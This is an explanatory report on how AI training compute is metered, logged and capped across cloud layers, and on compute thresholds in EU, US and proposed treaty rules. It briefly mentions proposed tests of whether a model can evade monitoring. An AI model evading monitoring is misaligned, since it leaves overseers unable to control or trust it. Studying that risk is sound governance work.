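# Logging and capping AI training compute in clouds and containers

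## How AI training runs on cloud machines, and who controls each layer

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It roughly indicates what the model can do and how much it cost to train. Most training happens on machines that are already metered, which belong to large cloud companies, smaller firms that rent out AI chips, or the AI developers themselves. Logging training compute means recording how much a customer or job has used, and capping it means setting a limit and enforcing it. How well either works depends on which part of the computing system measures the compute and who runs that part.

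### Training, inference and accelerators

A neural network is a large collection of numbers, called weights, which a computer combines with an input by multiplication and addition to produce an output. Training is the process of finding good weights. The computer runs a batch of examples through the network, measures how wrong the outputs are, calculates which direction to adjust each weight to reduce the error (the gradient), and adjusts the weights. A large run repeats this thousands or millions of times. Inference means using a network to produce outputs without changing its weights, as when a chatbot answers a question. Training can include a lot of inference, because some methods have the model generate answers and then learn from them.

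Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each typically one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these operations performed per second. Most of the operations in training are part of matrix multiplications. An accelerator is a chip built for this arithmetic, such as a GPU or one of Google's TPUs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that accelerators are fast because they have many small cores, each of which can apply a simple operation to a whole array of numbers in one step.

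A single accelerator is far too slow to train a large model. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip that sustains, say, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take 10¹⁰ seconds, a little over 300 years, to do that much computation. Ten thousand such chips would take about twelve days if they never waited for one another. In practice they do wait, because developers split the model, the data or both across the chips, which then have to exchange partial results repeatedly. A slow network therefore leaves expensive hardware idle. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes large-scale training as the work of hundreds or thousands of accelerators with fast links between them, running for weeks or months. Inference needs much less traffic between chips.

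The accelerators sit in servers, often eight to a server. Fast cables and switches join the servers into a cluster. A data centre is the building that powers and cools one or more clusters.

### One training job, layer by layer

Suppose a developer rents a thousand accelerators from a compute provider. The developer is then the provider's tenant, which means its software runs on the provider's machines.

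The job starts with an account, which links everything the customer later uses to a name and a means of payment. The provider can decline to open the account, refuse it more hardware, or suspend it. Requests from the account go to the provider's control plane, the software that matches requests to machines. Heim and colleagues describe management software that allocates hardware and records which customer holds it so the provider can bill for it, and monitoring software that tracks power consumption, temperature and network status.

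The next layer is the physical servers, or hosts. On many clouds, a program called a hypervisor divides a server into virtual machines, so that each tenant gets what looks like a separate computer with its own operating system. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon's cloud division runs the host operating system, the virtualisation layer and everything beneath them, while the customer runs the guest operating system and the applications. NVIDIA, the largest maker of accelerators, recommends in its *Workload Isolation* guidance that each virtual worker machine serve only one tenant. This also helps with metering, because every hour of the machine's use can then be attributed to one customer.

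A bare-metal server has no hypervisor, so the tenant's software runs directly on the hardware. CoreWeave, a US company that specialises in renting out GPUs, uses bare metal, while Nebius and Crusoe use virtual machines, according to *ClusterMAX 2.0*, SemiAnalysis' rating of GPU cloud providers.

Even on bare metal, the provider keeps some control of the server through a small separate computer attached to it. AWS's *Passive communications design* describes a controller that takes authenticated commands from the control system and can start, stop or reset the host. Without a hypervisor, it works directly on the main board. The control system also polls the controller for usage metrics. CoreWeave's *Nimbus* software runs on a processor card in each server, isolated from the server's main processor. The card manages which private network the server belongs to. By design, a tenant's full administrative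 rights over the server do not extend to the card.

A cloud provider can control a machine without being able to see what runs on it. AWS says that on its Nitro servers, no operator, however senior, can log in to a host or read the memory of a customer's machine, and maintenance goes through a restricted set of logged commands. As a result, its engineers cannot debug certain rare faults in place. Under this design, AWS can count the hours a customer's machine runs and shut it down, but cannot look inside to see whether it was training a language model or simulating the weather.

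On the machine, the training program usually runs in a container. A container packages a program and runs it in isolation, but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with its host (NIST, 2017). Whoever administers that kernel can see the processes in the container and limit the processor time, memory and devices they can use.

A thousand accelerators, at eight per server, take up 125 servers, and an orchestrator such as Kubernetes or Slurm starts the right program on each. The *Overview* of Slurm by SchedMD, its developer, lists three functions: allocating machines to users for a time, starting and monitoring their work, and managing the queue when demand exceeds supply. An orchestrator can therefore delay or refuse a job. However, accounting is an optional add-on in Slurm.

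The accelerator is the bottom layer. The server's processor sends it small programs that do the matrix arithmetic, and counters on the chip record which cores are active and how much data moves to and from memory.

Who controls these layers depends on how the developer gets its machines. With a managed training service, the developer submits a job and the provider runs it. A developer that rents servers runs the job itself, and one with its own cluster has no outside provider.

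| Layer | What its controller can observe | What its controller can refuse | Managed service | Rented machines | Own cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer account | Identity, payments, hardware requested | New accounts, larger quotas, continued access | Provider | Provider | Developer |
| Control system | Which machines each customer holds, and for how long | Allocation of machines | Provider | Provider | Developer |
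| Physical host | Power, temperature, network traffic | Power, network connection | Provider | Provider | Developer |
| Virtual machine or bare-metal server | Processes and files in the operating system | Logins, programs | Provider | Mostly tenant | Developer |
| Container | The program and its use of memory and processor | Resources beyond a set amount | Provider runs it, tenant may supply the contents | Tenant | Developer |
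| Orchestrator | Each job's owner, size and duration | Jobs over a limit | Provider | Provider, tenant or both | Developer |
| Accelerator | Activity counters, memory use, power | Access to the chip | Provider | Provider owns the chip, tenant's program drives it | Developer |

### Managed services, rented machines and own clusters

The table shows who controls each layer, but a provider may choose to see less than it could, as AWS does. Managed services also vary a lot. SageMaker, the service in AWS's *Model training* guide, takes the customer's data and a built-in algorithm, a training script or a whole container, then sets up the machines. If the account lacks the quota for those machines, SageMaker returns an error and does not run the job.

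Thinking Machines' *Tinker* handles more of the work for the customer. The customer writes a training loop that runs on an ordinary computer without accelerators. The loop sends instructions such as "calculate the gradients for this batch" or "update the weights", and the provider carries them out on its own GPUs. The provider therefore has the model, the batch and the number of steps, which is most of the information needed to count FLOPs. Tinker offers low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights on top of an existing open model, but it does not offer training of large models from scratch, where most concern about compute has focused.

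When AI training runs on rented machines, the cloud provider and the customer each control some of the layers. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) gives the customer of such a service control over operating systems, storage and applications, but not over the underlying infrastructure. Actual contracts divide control differently. CoreWeave, which runs Kubernetes directly on its bare-metal servers, also controls the operating-system image, the drivers and the central components of Kubernetes, which is more than the NIST definition suggests. The customer chooses when to install new versions and owns the containers, jobs and data.

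If a tenant changes a component that CoreWeave manages, CoreWeave's automation changes it back. But the tenant installs Kueue, a tool that queues jobs and applies quotas to them, and controls its quotas. A cap in Kueue can keep one of the tenant's teams from crowding out another, but it doesn't restrain the tenant, who can raise it at any time.

A developer that trains on its own cluster controls every layer, though there can still be some separation inside the company. Mell and Grance's "private cloud" serves several business units of a single organisation, and an infrastructure team can meter and limit a research team much as a provider would a customer. These limits guard against a careless researcher, but the company can decide to override them. Heim and colleagues argue that a developer and provider that are the same firm, or close partners, have unusually strong incentives to collude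 on false reports, since both gain from rapid progress. They suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspection for such cases, which are not rare. They point to Google, which builds data centres for its own products, and to the financial ties between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon.

### Metering, logging, capping and stopping

Metering means measuring a quantity such as accelerator-hours (one accelerator allocated for one hour, busy or idle) or power. Logging means storing those measurements with a time and an identity attached. Capping means setting a limit and comparing use against it, and stopping means ending the work or withholding the machines. A provider can do one of these without the next, for example by logging use without capping it, or by setting a cap that only triggers a warning email.

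According to AWS's *StoppingCondition* reference page, a SageMaker customer can set a maximum running time for a training job. The default is one day, and the most AWS allows is 28 days. When the time is up, SageMaker sends the program a termination signal, and the program has 120 seconds to save its weights before the job ends. AWS offers this limit as a way to cap costs, and it seems well suited to that, but it is a poor cap on training compute. A job on 800 accelerators gets the same 28 days as a job on 8 and can do a hundred times the arithmetic. The limit also applies to each job separately, so it does not cap the total for a training run that spans several jobs.

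Operators meter and limit computing use for ordinary commercial reasons. Mell and Grance list "measured service", the automatic metering and control of resource use, as one of the five essential characteristics of cloud computing, and customers typically pay for the amount they use. A shared cluster also needs queues and quotas so that one user's large job doesn't keep everyone else waiting.

Policymakers became interested for different reasons. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual three: large training runs are detectable because they need physical sites and a lot of power, governments can exclude people from advanced chips, and operations can be counted. Shavit's paper was an early attempt to turn this into a working design. Firmware on each accelerator occasionally saves a copy of the weights in the chip's memory, and the developer keeps a transcript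 of every training run. Inspectors take a random sample of chips and check that the saved weights match a declared transcript, while governments track chip sales so that nobody can secretly stockpile them. Shavit assumes that a developer would break the rules only if it could still look compliant. He acknowledges that the design doesn't cover small training runs and that hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold, many without the necessary security features.

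Heim and colleagues later proposed that cloud companies act as intermediaries between regulators and developers. This would require fewer new systems because it starts from records the companies already hold. Ansari's ratings support starting with existing records, because billing records and similar data are usable now, whereas a tamper-resistant FLOP counter on the chip still needs research and development. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists workload classification, workload verification and the enforcement of compute limits as unsolved problems. According to Ansari, the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

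It is harder to establish who controls a compute measurement than to produce one. A tenant who administers the operating system can alter what a meter inside it reports. Reading the chip's own counters does not solve this because, as Ansari notes, they are accessible through firmware and were designed for debugging, not to resist tampering. The tenant cannot alter the provider's billing records, but the provider can, and on a developer's own cluster one company could change everything. Attestation, in which hardware cryptographically signs a statement of its identity and the software it is running, is one attempt to address this problem. For each meter, log, cap and stop, the question is who could falsify or override it, and whether that is the party it is meant to restrain.

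## Choosing the quantity to count and the threshold

A compute provider's billing system records accelerator-hours, while most laws about AI training refer to FLOP. Converting between the two is fairly easy. It is harder to decide which quantity to count, where to set the threshold, and what should happen when a developer reaches it.

### One training run in four units

Suppose a developer rents 10,000 H100s, a widely used NVIDIA accelerator with a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a little over 23 days. If the job runs at 50% utilisation, meaning it achieves half of the chips' peak FLOP/s, it uses 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the EU's threshold. The provider records about 5.6 million accelerator-hours, which cost about $11 million at an assumed price of $2 per hour. The cluster's peak capacity is just under 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. A rule could set its threshold in total FLOP, accelerator-hours,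 dollars or cluster capacity.

| Quantity | What it captures | Who can measure it | When it is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative FLOP | Arithmetic spent on one model | The developer; a provider can estimate it | As a forecast before training, and exactly only once work on the model ends |
| Chip capacity (TPP or FLOP/s) | What the hardware could do | Chip maker, exporter, owner of the site | Before anyone uses the hardware |
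| Accelerator-hours | Hardware that a customer held, busy or idle | Compute provider | Continuously |
| Money | The price of the chips, and perhaps of staff and data | The developer; a provider knows its own invoices | When the invoice arrives or the accounts close |

Cumulative FLOP is the only one of these quantities that is specific to a particular model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) prefer it because it combines the number of weights and the number of training examples, so the Commission can set one threshold instead of two. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues for using it as a first filter. According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), Heim and Koessler's reasons are that compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it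 early, and that outsiders can verify it. Outside verification is still largely a hope, since regulators rely on the developers' own figures.

Chip capacity is useful for controlling sales. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is calculated as follows:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

For the H100 this gives 989 × 16, or about 15,800. A chip that performs twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16 gets the same score at either precision. The Commission's FLOP count instead gives every operation equal weight, whatever its bit length.

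An export official can calculate a chip's TPP from its specification sheet before the chip ships. But an unused H100 has the same TPP as one that has trained models for a year. A limit on a cluster's FLOP/s has a similar weakness, since it restricts how fast a developer can train but not how much. The cluster in the example would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU threshold, after running for about 230 days.

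Accelerator-hours are the easiest quantity for a provider to count, because counting them requires no access to the tenant's software. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that providers already bill in chip-hours, which they can convert to operations. Under their proposal, as Ansari describes it, a provider would track each customer's running total and set warnings at fixed fractions of the legal threshold. The conversion depends on utilisation, though. At 30% instead of 50%, the same 10²⁵ FLOP would take 9.4 million accelerator-hours. A provider that doesn't know the utilisation can assume the chips ran at their peak throughout, which gives an upper bound on the operations performed. A cap in accelerator-hours also has to specify the type of chip, since faster chips perform more operations per hour.

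Money is the least precise of the four. Rental prices change with the market and with discounts, and a developer that owns its chips pays no rent at all. Someone also has to decide whether salaries and data purchases count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* treats both cost and compute as promising metrics because they let regulators focus on the most advanced developers and spare small ones. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, defines the models by compute but uses revenue to spare smaller developers. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

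### Thresholds for reporting and thresholds for prohibition

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Developers may train models above this threshold, but they must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and secure them against theft.

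The European Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before they begin the large pre-training run, the first and usually longest stage of training. It allows the estimate to be off by up to 30%. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining the method. If it is below, the developer must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute use for the whole life of the model.

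A developer whose model exceeds the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold can argue that it is not among the most advanced, but must supply the evidence. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A lower figure of 10²³ FLOP indicates which models count as general-purpose, among those that can generate language, or images or video from text.

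On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained powers to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting their sale and imposing fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems did not change this timetable.

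In the US, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also asked for reports. Tech Policy Press' *Cloud Wars* quotes its threshold as 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". Ansari notes a second threshold, for clusters with more than 10²⁰ operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second. Such a cluster could in principle perform 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days, so the government would have learned about the hardware before or soon after anyone used it for a reportable run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same 10²⁶ figure in SB 53 later that year.

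Proposed international treaties go further and would ban training above a certain size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals and finds thresholds in four, all from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al.), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al.), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al.), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre).

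| Rule or proposal | Date | Reporting, monitoring or licensing above | Prohibition above | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force August 2024; figure from July 2025 guidelines | 10²³ FLOP | None | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | In force August 2024 | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
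| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | 10²⁶ operations per model; 10²⁰ operations per second per cluster | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | None | In force since January 2026 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2025 | None given | 10²⁵ FLOP | Proposal |
| Scher and colleagues | 2025 | Monitoring: 10²² FLOP; 16 H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ FLOP for post-training | Proposal |
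| Miotti and colleagues | 2025 | Licence: 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10²⁷ FLOP; 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | Proposal |
| Aguirre | 2025 | Licence: 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 10²⁷ FLOP; 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Proposal |

The highest proposed threshold for banning training runs is a thousand times the lowest. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs a tenth the size of those that developers must report to the Commission, while Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would permit runs well above the reporting threshold under licence.

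Under the proposal by Miotti and colleagues, the speed limit would restrict most developers long before the limit on total compute did. The speed cap of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, which would need more than three years at peak speed to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre's cap is ten times higher, so a cluster at that cap could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months.

A ban needs much better metering than a reporting duty does. If a developer discovers after training that its model took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP rather than the 9 × 10²⁴ it had estimated, it can send the Commission a late notification. Nobody can undo a prohibited run, because the weights already exist, so the operator has to count during the run and stop it early enough to allow for error. If the true total may be 30% above the estimate, a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP means stopping when the meter reads about 7.7 × 10²³.

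### The weakening link between compute and capability

A FLOP threshold makes sense only if models trained with more compute are generally more capable or more dangerous. That relationship still holds, but the compute needed to reach a given capability falls quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many AI tests on a single scale to compare models across years. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers need about a sixth of the compute to reach the same capability a year later. At that pace, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about fifteen months and 10²⁴ in just over two and a half years.

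This is a serious problem for a rule meant to keep a specific capability out of reach. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), from the research institute RAND, models each actor as weighing the value of a capability against the cost of getting it. As hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, the value exceeds the cost for more actors. A fixed threshold would cover the first developer to reach the capability and then fewer and fewer of those that followed.

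On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the company's Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train. These include some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Many took far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site ITHome. If California counts operations as Anthropic does, these models fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and may well cover many of them, but Kaplan did not give a figure for each model.

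Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is compatible with the disclosure because developers find more efficient algorithms by running compute-intensive experiments, and the total for one finished model leaves out most of those experiments. A company's total compute may therefore remain a good guide to its progress even as the figure for each model becomes less useful.

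Developers also divide up compute differently now. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of the total, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI argues that developers now get much of their improvement from later training and from data generated by other models, and that regulators often don't count this compute. Users can also improve a model's results after training by letting it work for longer. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that evaluators measured higher capability when they let AI agents use more compute on each task. No training threshold covers that compute, although a provider's meters would record it.

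Developers can also plan around a fixed threshold. If crossing it brings expensive duties, a developer near it has a reason to stop just short or to shift effort into work that the rule doesn't count. According to Ansari, RAND's 2025 game-theoretic study notes that checks on customers' identities depend on measurements that reveal who the user is and what they intend, rather than on a compute threshold. A provider could therefore keep investigating a suspicious customer whose recorded total is small. This makes a threshold less important as a defence but hardly replaces it, since a provider still needs some way to decide which of its thousands of customers to look at.

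### Moving the threshold and testing the model

One reply to these objections is to change the threshold as technology changes, but supporters of this disagree about whether to raise or lower it because they want it to do different things. A regulator who wants to watch only the most advanced models has to raise the threshold as more developers reach the old level, while one who wants to keep a particular dangerous capability under control has to lower it as that capability takes less compute to develop.

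The main argument for raising the threshold is the number of models expected to exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably do so within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite calls from experts and EU governments. According to Ansari, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, recommended 10²⁶ FLOP with periodic reviews. That advice looks worse after Kaplan's disclosure, because at 10²⁶ FLOP the EU would no longer presume that most of the Claude models released in 2026 pose systemic risk, and the Commission would have to designate the important ones individually.

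A lower threshold covers many more people. In the earlier example, 10²⁵ FLOP took 5.6 million accelerator-hours. Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring at 10²² FLOP, which takes about 5,600 accelerator-hours, or two weeks on 16 H100s. At $2 per accelerator-hour, that costs about $11,000, which a university research group could easily afford.

Undeclared hardware also becomes harder to find as the threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that satellites can usually detect. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of at least that size worldwide. A site with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container, and 10,000 to 30,000 data centres draw as much power as one. They conclude that finding hidden sites would become unworkable before the other parts of enforcement did.

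The Commission can already adjust the EU figure by issuing a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, but Ansari notes that the AI Act contains no automatic formula. A formula would let developers predict the threshold, which matters when they plan training months ahead. It could divide the threshold by an estimate of each year's efficiency gain, but any error in that estimate would make the threshold wrong too. Alternatively, it could set the threshold at some fraction of the largest run so far, but regulators would need to know the size of that run, and Kaplan's remark about public estimates suggests that outsiders often don't.

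Another reply is to measure capability as well. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. (Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task, rewarding the better ones.)

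According to ITHome, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on a version of Epoch AI's capability index that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have restricted GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests on the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and independent auditors inside the companies.

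Such tests are better evidence of danger than a FLOP count, but they come late. A developer can run them on saved copies of a model during training, though a model that scores low halfway through may still score high at the end. A compute provider usually can't run them, because the tenant holds the model, but it can count accelerator-hours from the first day and stop the machines at a set total.

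It therefore seems best to use compute to decide which models need examination, and capability tests to decide what happens to them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes the threshold as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. Heim and Koessler take the same view and expect regulators to update thresholds and add other metrics over time. A ban is harder to defend on these grounds because it treats the filter as the final decision. Its supporters would have to argue that waiting for test results is too dangerous.

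### What to include in the total

A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP needs a rule for which compute counts, or people can disagree about whether a model exceeds it. The European Commission has published the most detailed guidance. It says developers should generally count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, particularly any that directly updated its weights. Pre-training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually for a narrower purpose) and the weight updates in reinforcement learning therefore all count. Compute that the same company uses to develop the model after it goes on sale also counts, because the Commission treats that work as part of the same model.

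A separate rule covers fine-tuning by a different company. That company becomes responsible as a provider, the AI Act's term for a company that puts a model on the market, only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* also gives fixed limits of a third of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for those with systemic risk. The European Commission says that most fine-tuning will fall below the limit, as intended, but a small and dangerous modification can also escape the rule. Scher and colleagues address this with a separate ban on post-training, set at a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP.

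Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find those 10. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other online data. By the same logic, the compute used to generate a model's answers during reinforcement learning would seem to count, even for unsuccessful answers. The compute used to train a separate reward model, which scores those answers, does not count.

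The largest exclusion is probably in distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the original, or parent, model. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a parent and another 4 × 10²⁴ to produce a smaller model that learns from it, including the compute for generating training data with the parent. The smaller model stays below the threshold, although much of its ability comes from the larger run. But counting the parent's compute in full would add the same 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the total of every small model trained from it, even if there were ten. A log that records each model's parent would let a regulator see the connection without counting the same compute ten times.

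Whether a failed run counts depends on what the developer gained from it. The Commission excludes experiments whose only benefit is what people learn from them, such as research into more efficient training methods or attempts at synthetic data whose results the developer discards. It also excludes evaluations and safety tests. Its list of exclusions does not mention the common case in which a run crashes and the developer restarts it from weights saved some hours earlier. The compute used between the save and the crash added nothing to the final model, so there is a good argument for excluding it, but the provider's meter recorded it too.

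A provider's total will usually be higher than the legal one because it includes experiments, evaluations, crashes and idle time, which the provider can't separate using billing records alone. It would be sensible for the provider to log all of a customer's accelerator-hours, have the developer state the purpose of each job when it starts, and subtract excluded work only if the developer has records to support the claim. A hard cap could apply to the gross total, with some allowance for ordinary waste, because a developer close to the limit has an incentive to describe training as an experiment.

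## Calculating training compute from usage records

Comparing a provider's accelerator-hours with a threshold in FLOP requires estimating how much arithmetic the chips did in that time. One standard method starts from the hardware, and the other starts from the size of the model and the amount of training data.

### The hardware method

The European Commission gives the hardware estimate as

C = N × L × H × U

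C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of accelerators, L is how long they ran in seconds, and H is the peak FLOP/s of each one. U is utilisation, the share of that peak the job achieved. N × L is the provider's accelerator-hours converted to seconds.

An H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, so at 40% utilisation it does about 3.96 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 1.42 × 10¹⁸ per hour. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes about 70 million accelerator-hours, which is 146 days on 20,000 chips. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer can calculate each period separately and add the results. If the chips are of different types, the Commission averages their peaks, weighted by the number of each type.

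Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory, for other chips, and for calculations that must happen in a fixed order. *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben and colleagues' study for the Commission, puts the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. Developers generally calculate utilisation by comparing the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the system processes per second with the most it could process at peak. The "GPU utilisation" that monitoring tools display instead measures how much of the time a chip is busy, and a chip can be busy all the time while achieving a third of its peak performance.

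Some jobs fall below that range. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an open language model trained on A100s (an older NVIDIA chip), gives 21% for the main pre-training phase, 14% for a later phase on long texts and 8% for another on medium-length ones. Pre-training took about 235,000 accelerator-hours, which at 21% comes to 5.5 × 10²² FLOP. Assuming 40% would give 1.06 × 10²³ FLOP and put the model just above the Commission's 10²³ FLOP figure for general-purpose models instead of well below it.

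### The architecture method

The other estimate needs no information about the hardware:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters in the model (essentially its weights), and D is the number of tokens it processes in training. For each token, the forward pass, which produces the output, uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights, takes about twice as many, so the total is about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as the run above.

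The formula leaves out some of the computation in attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. This computation grows with the length of the text, but omitting it usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the simple formula with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. They recommend a more detailed formula if developers start to train mainly on texts longer than 100,000 tokens.

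Mistakes about P and D can cause much larger errors. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count towards P. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes training that starts from Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model with 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active. Using the total would give a compute figure about 23 times too high. D must include repeated passes over the data. One model in the Commission's examples was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion, and using the size of the dataset would give a figure 164 times too low.

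The factor of 6 also changes if the developer freezes some of the weights, so that training doesn't alter them. A frozen weight uses about 4 FLOP per token, because the computer still passes the error back through it but doesn't calculate an adjustment for it. Low-rank adaptation, the method that Tinker offers, freezes most of the weights.

A provider that rents out servers generally can't use the architecture method, because it sees neither the model nor the data, which developers often treat as trade secrets. For the hardware method, it can get N and L from its billing records and H from the chip's specification sheet if it knows the number format, but it has to ask for U, measure it or guess. A managed service that runs the training steps itself can use both methods.

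The European Commission accepts either method, or any other that stays within its 30% margin, as long as the developer documents its assumptions and the uncertainty. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page says this guidance is not legally binding but will guide enforcement.

### How the inputs change the answer

The same 70 million H100-hours can stand for very different amounts of training:

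| Assumption about the 70 million hours | Estimate in FLOP |
|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 16-bit, 20% utilisation | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 16-bit, 60% utilisation | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 16-bit, 40% utilisation, chips idle half the time | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 8-bit, 40% utilisation | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 16-bit, full peak | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 8-bit, full peak | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

Halving the bits in each number typically doubles the operations a chip can do per second. The Commission counts all operations equally, so a developer that trains in 8-bit instead of 16-bit reaches a threshold in about half the time, if utilisation stays the same. Erben and colleagues defend equal counting by arguing that models trained with the same number of operations in 32-bit and 16-bit perform almost equally well. They are less consistent about experimental models that replace most multiplications with simple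 additions. They suggest the factor of 6 could fall as low as 0.16 for these models, but they derive that figure from the energy each operation uses rather than the number of operations.

Sparsity ratings cause a similar doubling, but here it is an error. NVIDIA chips can skip half the weights if the developer has set them to zero in a particular pattern, and specification sheets often quote a peak that assumes this. For the H100 at 16 bits, that peak is about 1,979 trillion operations per second. Ordinary training doesn't use the pattern, so the calculation should use the "dense" peak of 989 trillion. Someone who uses the larger figure and still assumes 40% utilisation will report 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the example run.

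It is easy to underestimate idle time when you know only the size of the cluster and the dates of the run. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes training a model called Soofi S on up to 512 B200s, a newer NVIDIA chip, from 24 March to 13 May 2026. Running all 512 chips for 50 days would total about 614,000 accelerator-hours, but the run used about 253,000. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but "up to" suggests that the developers used fewer chips for much of the time.

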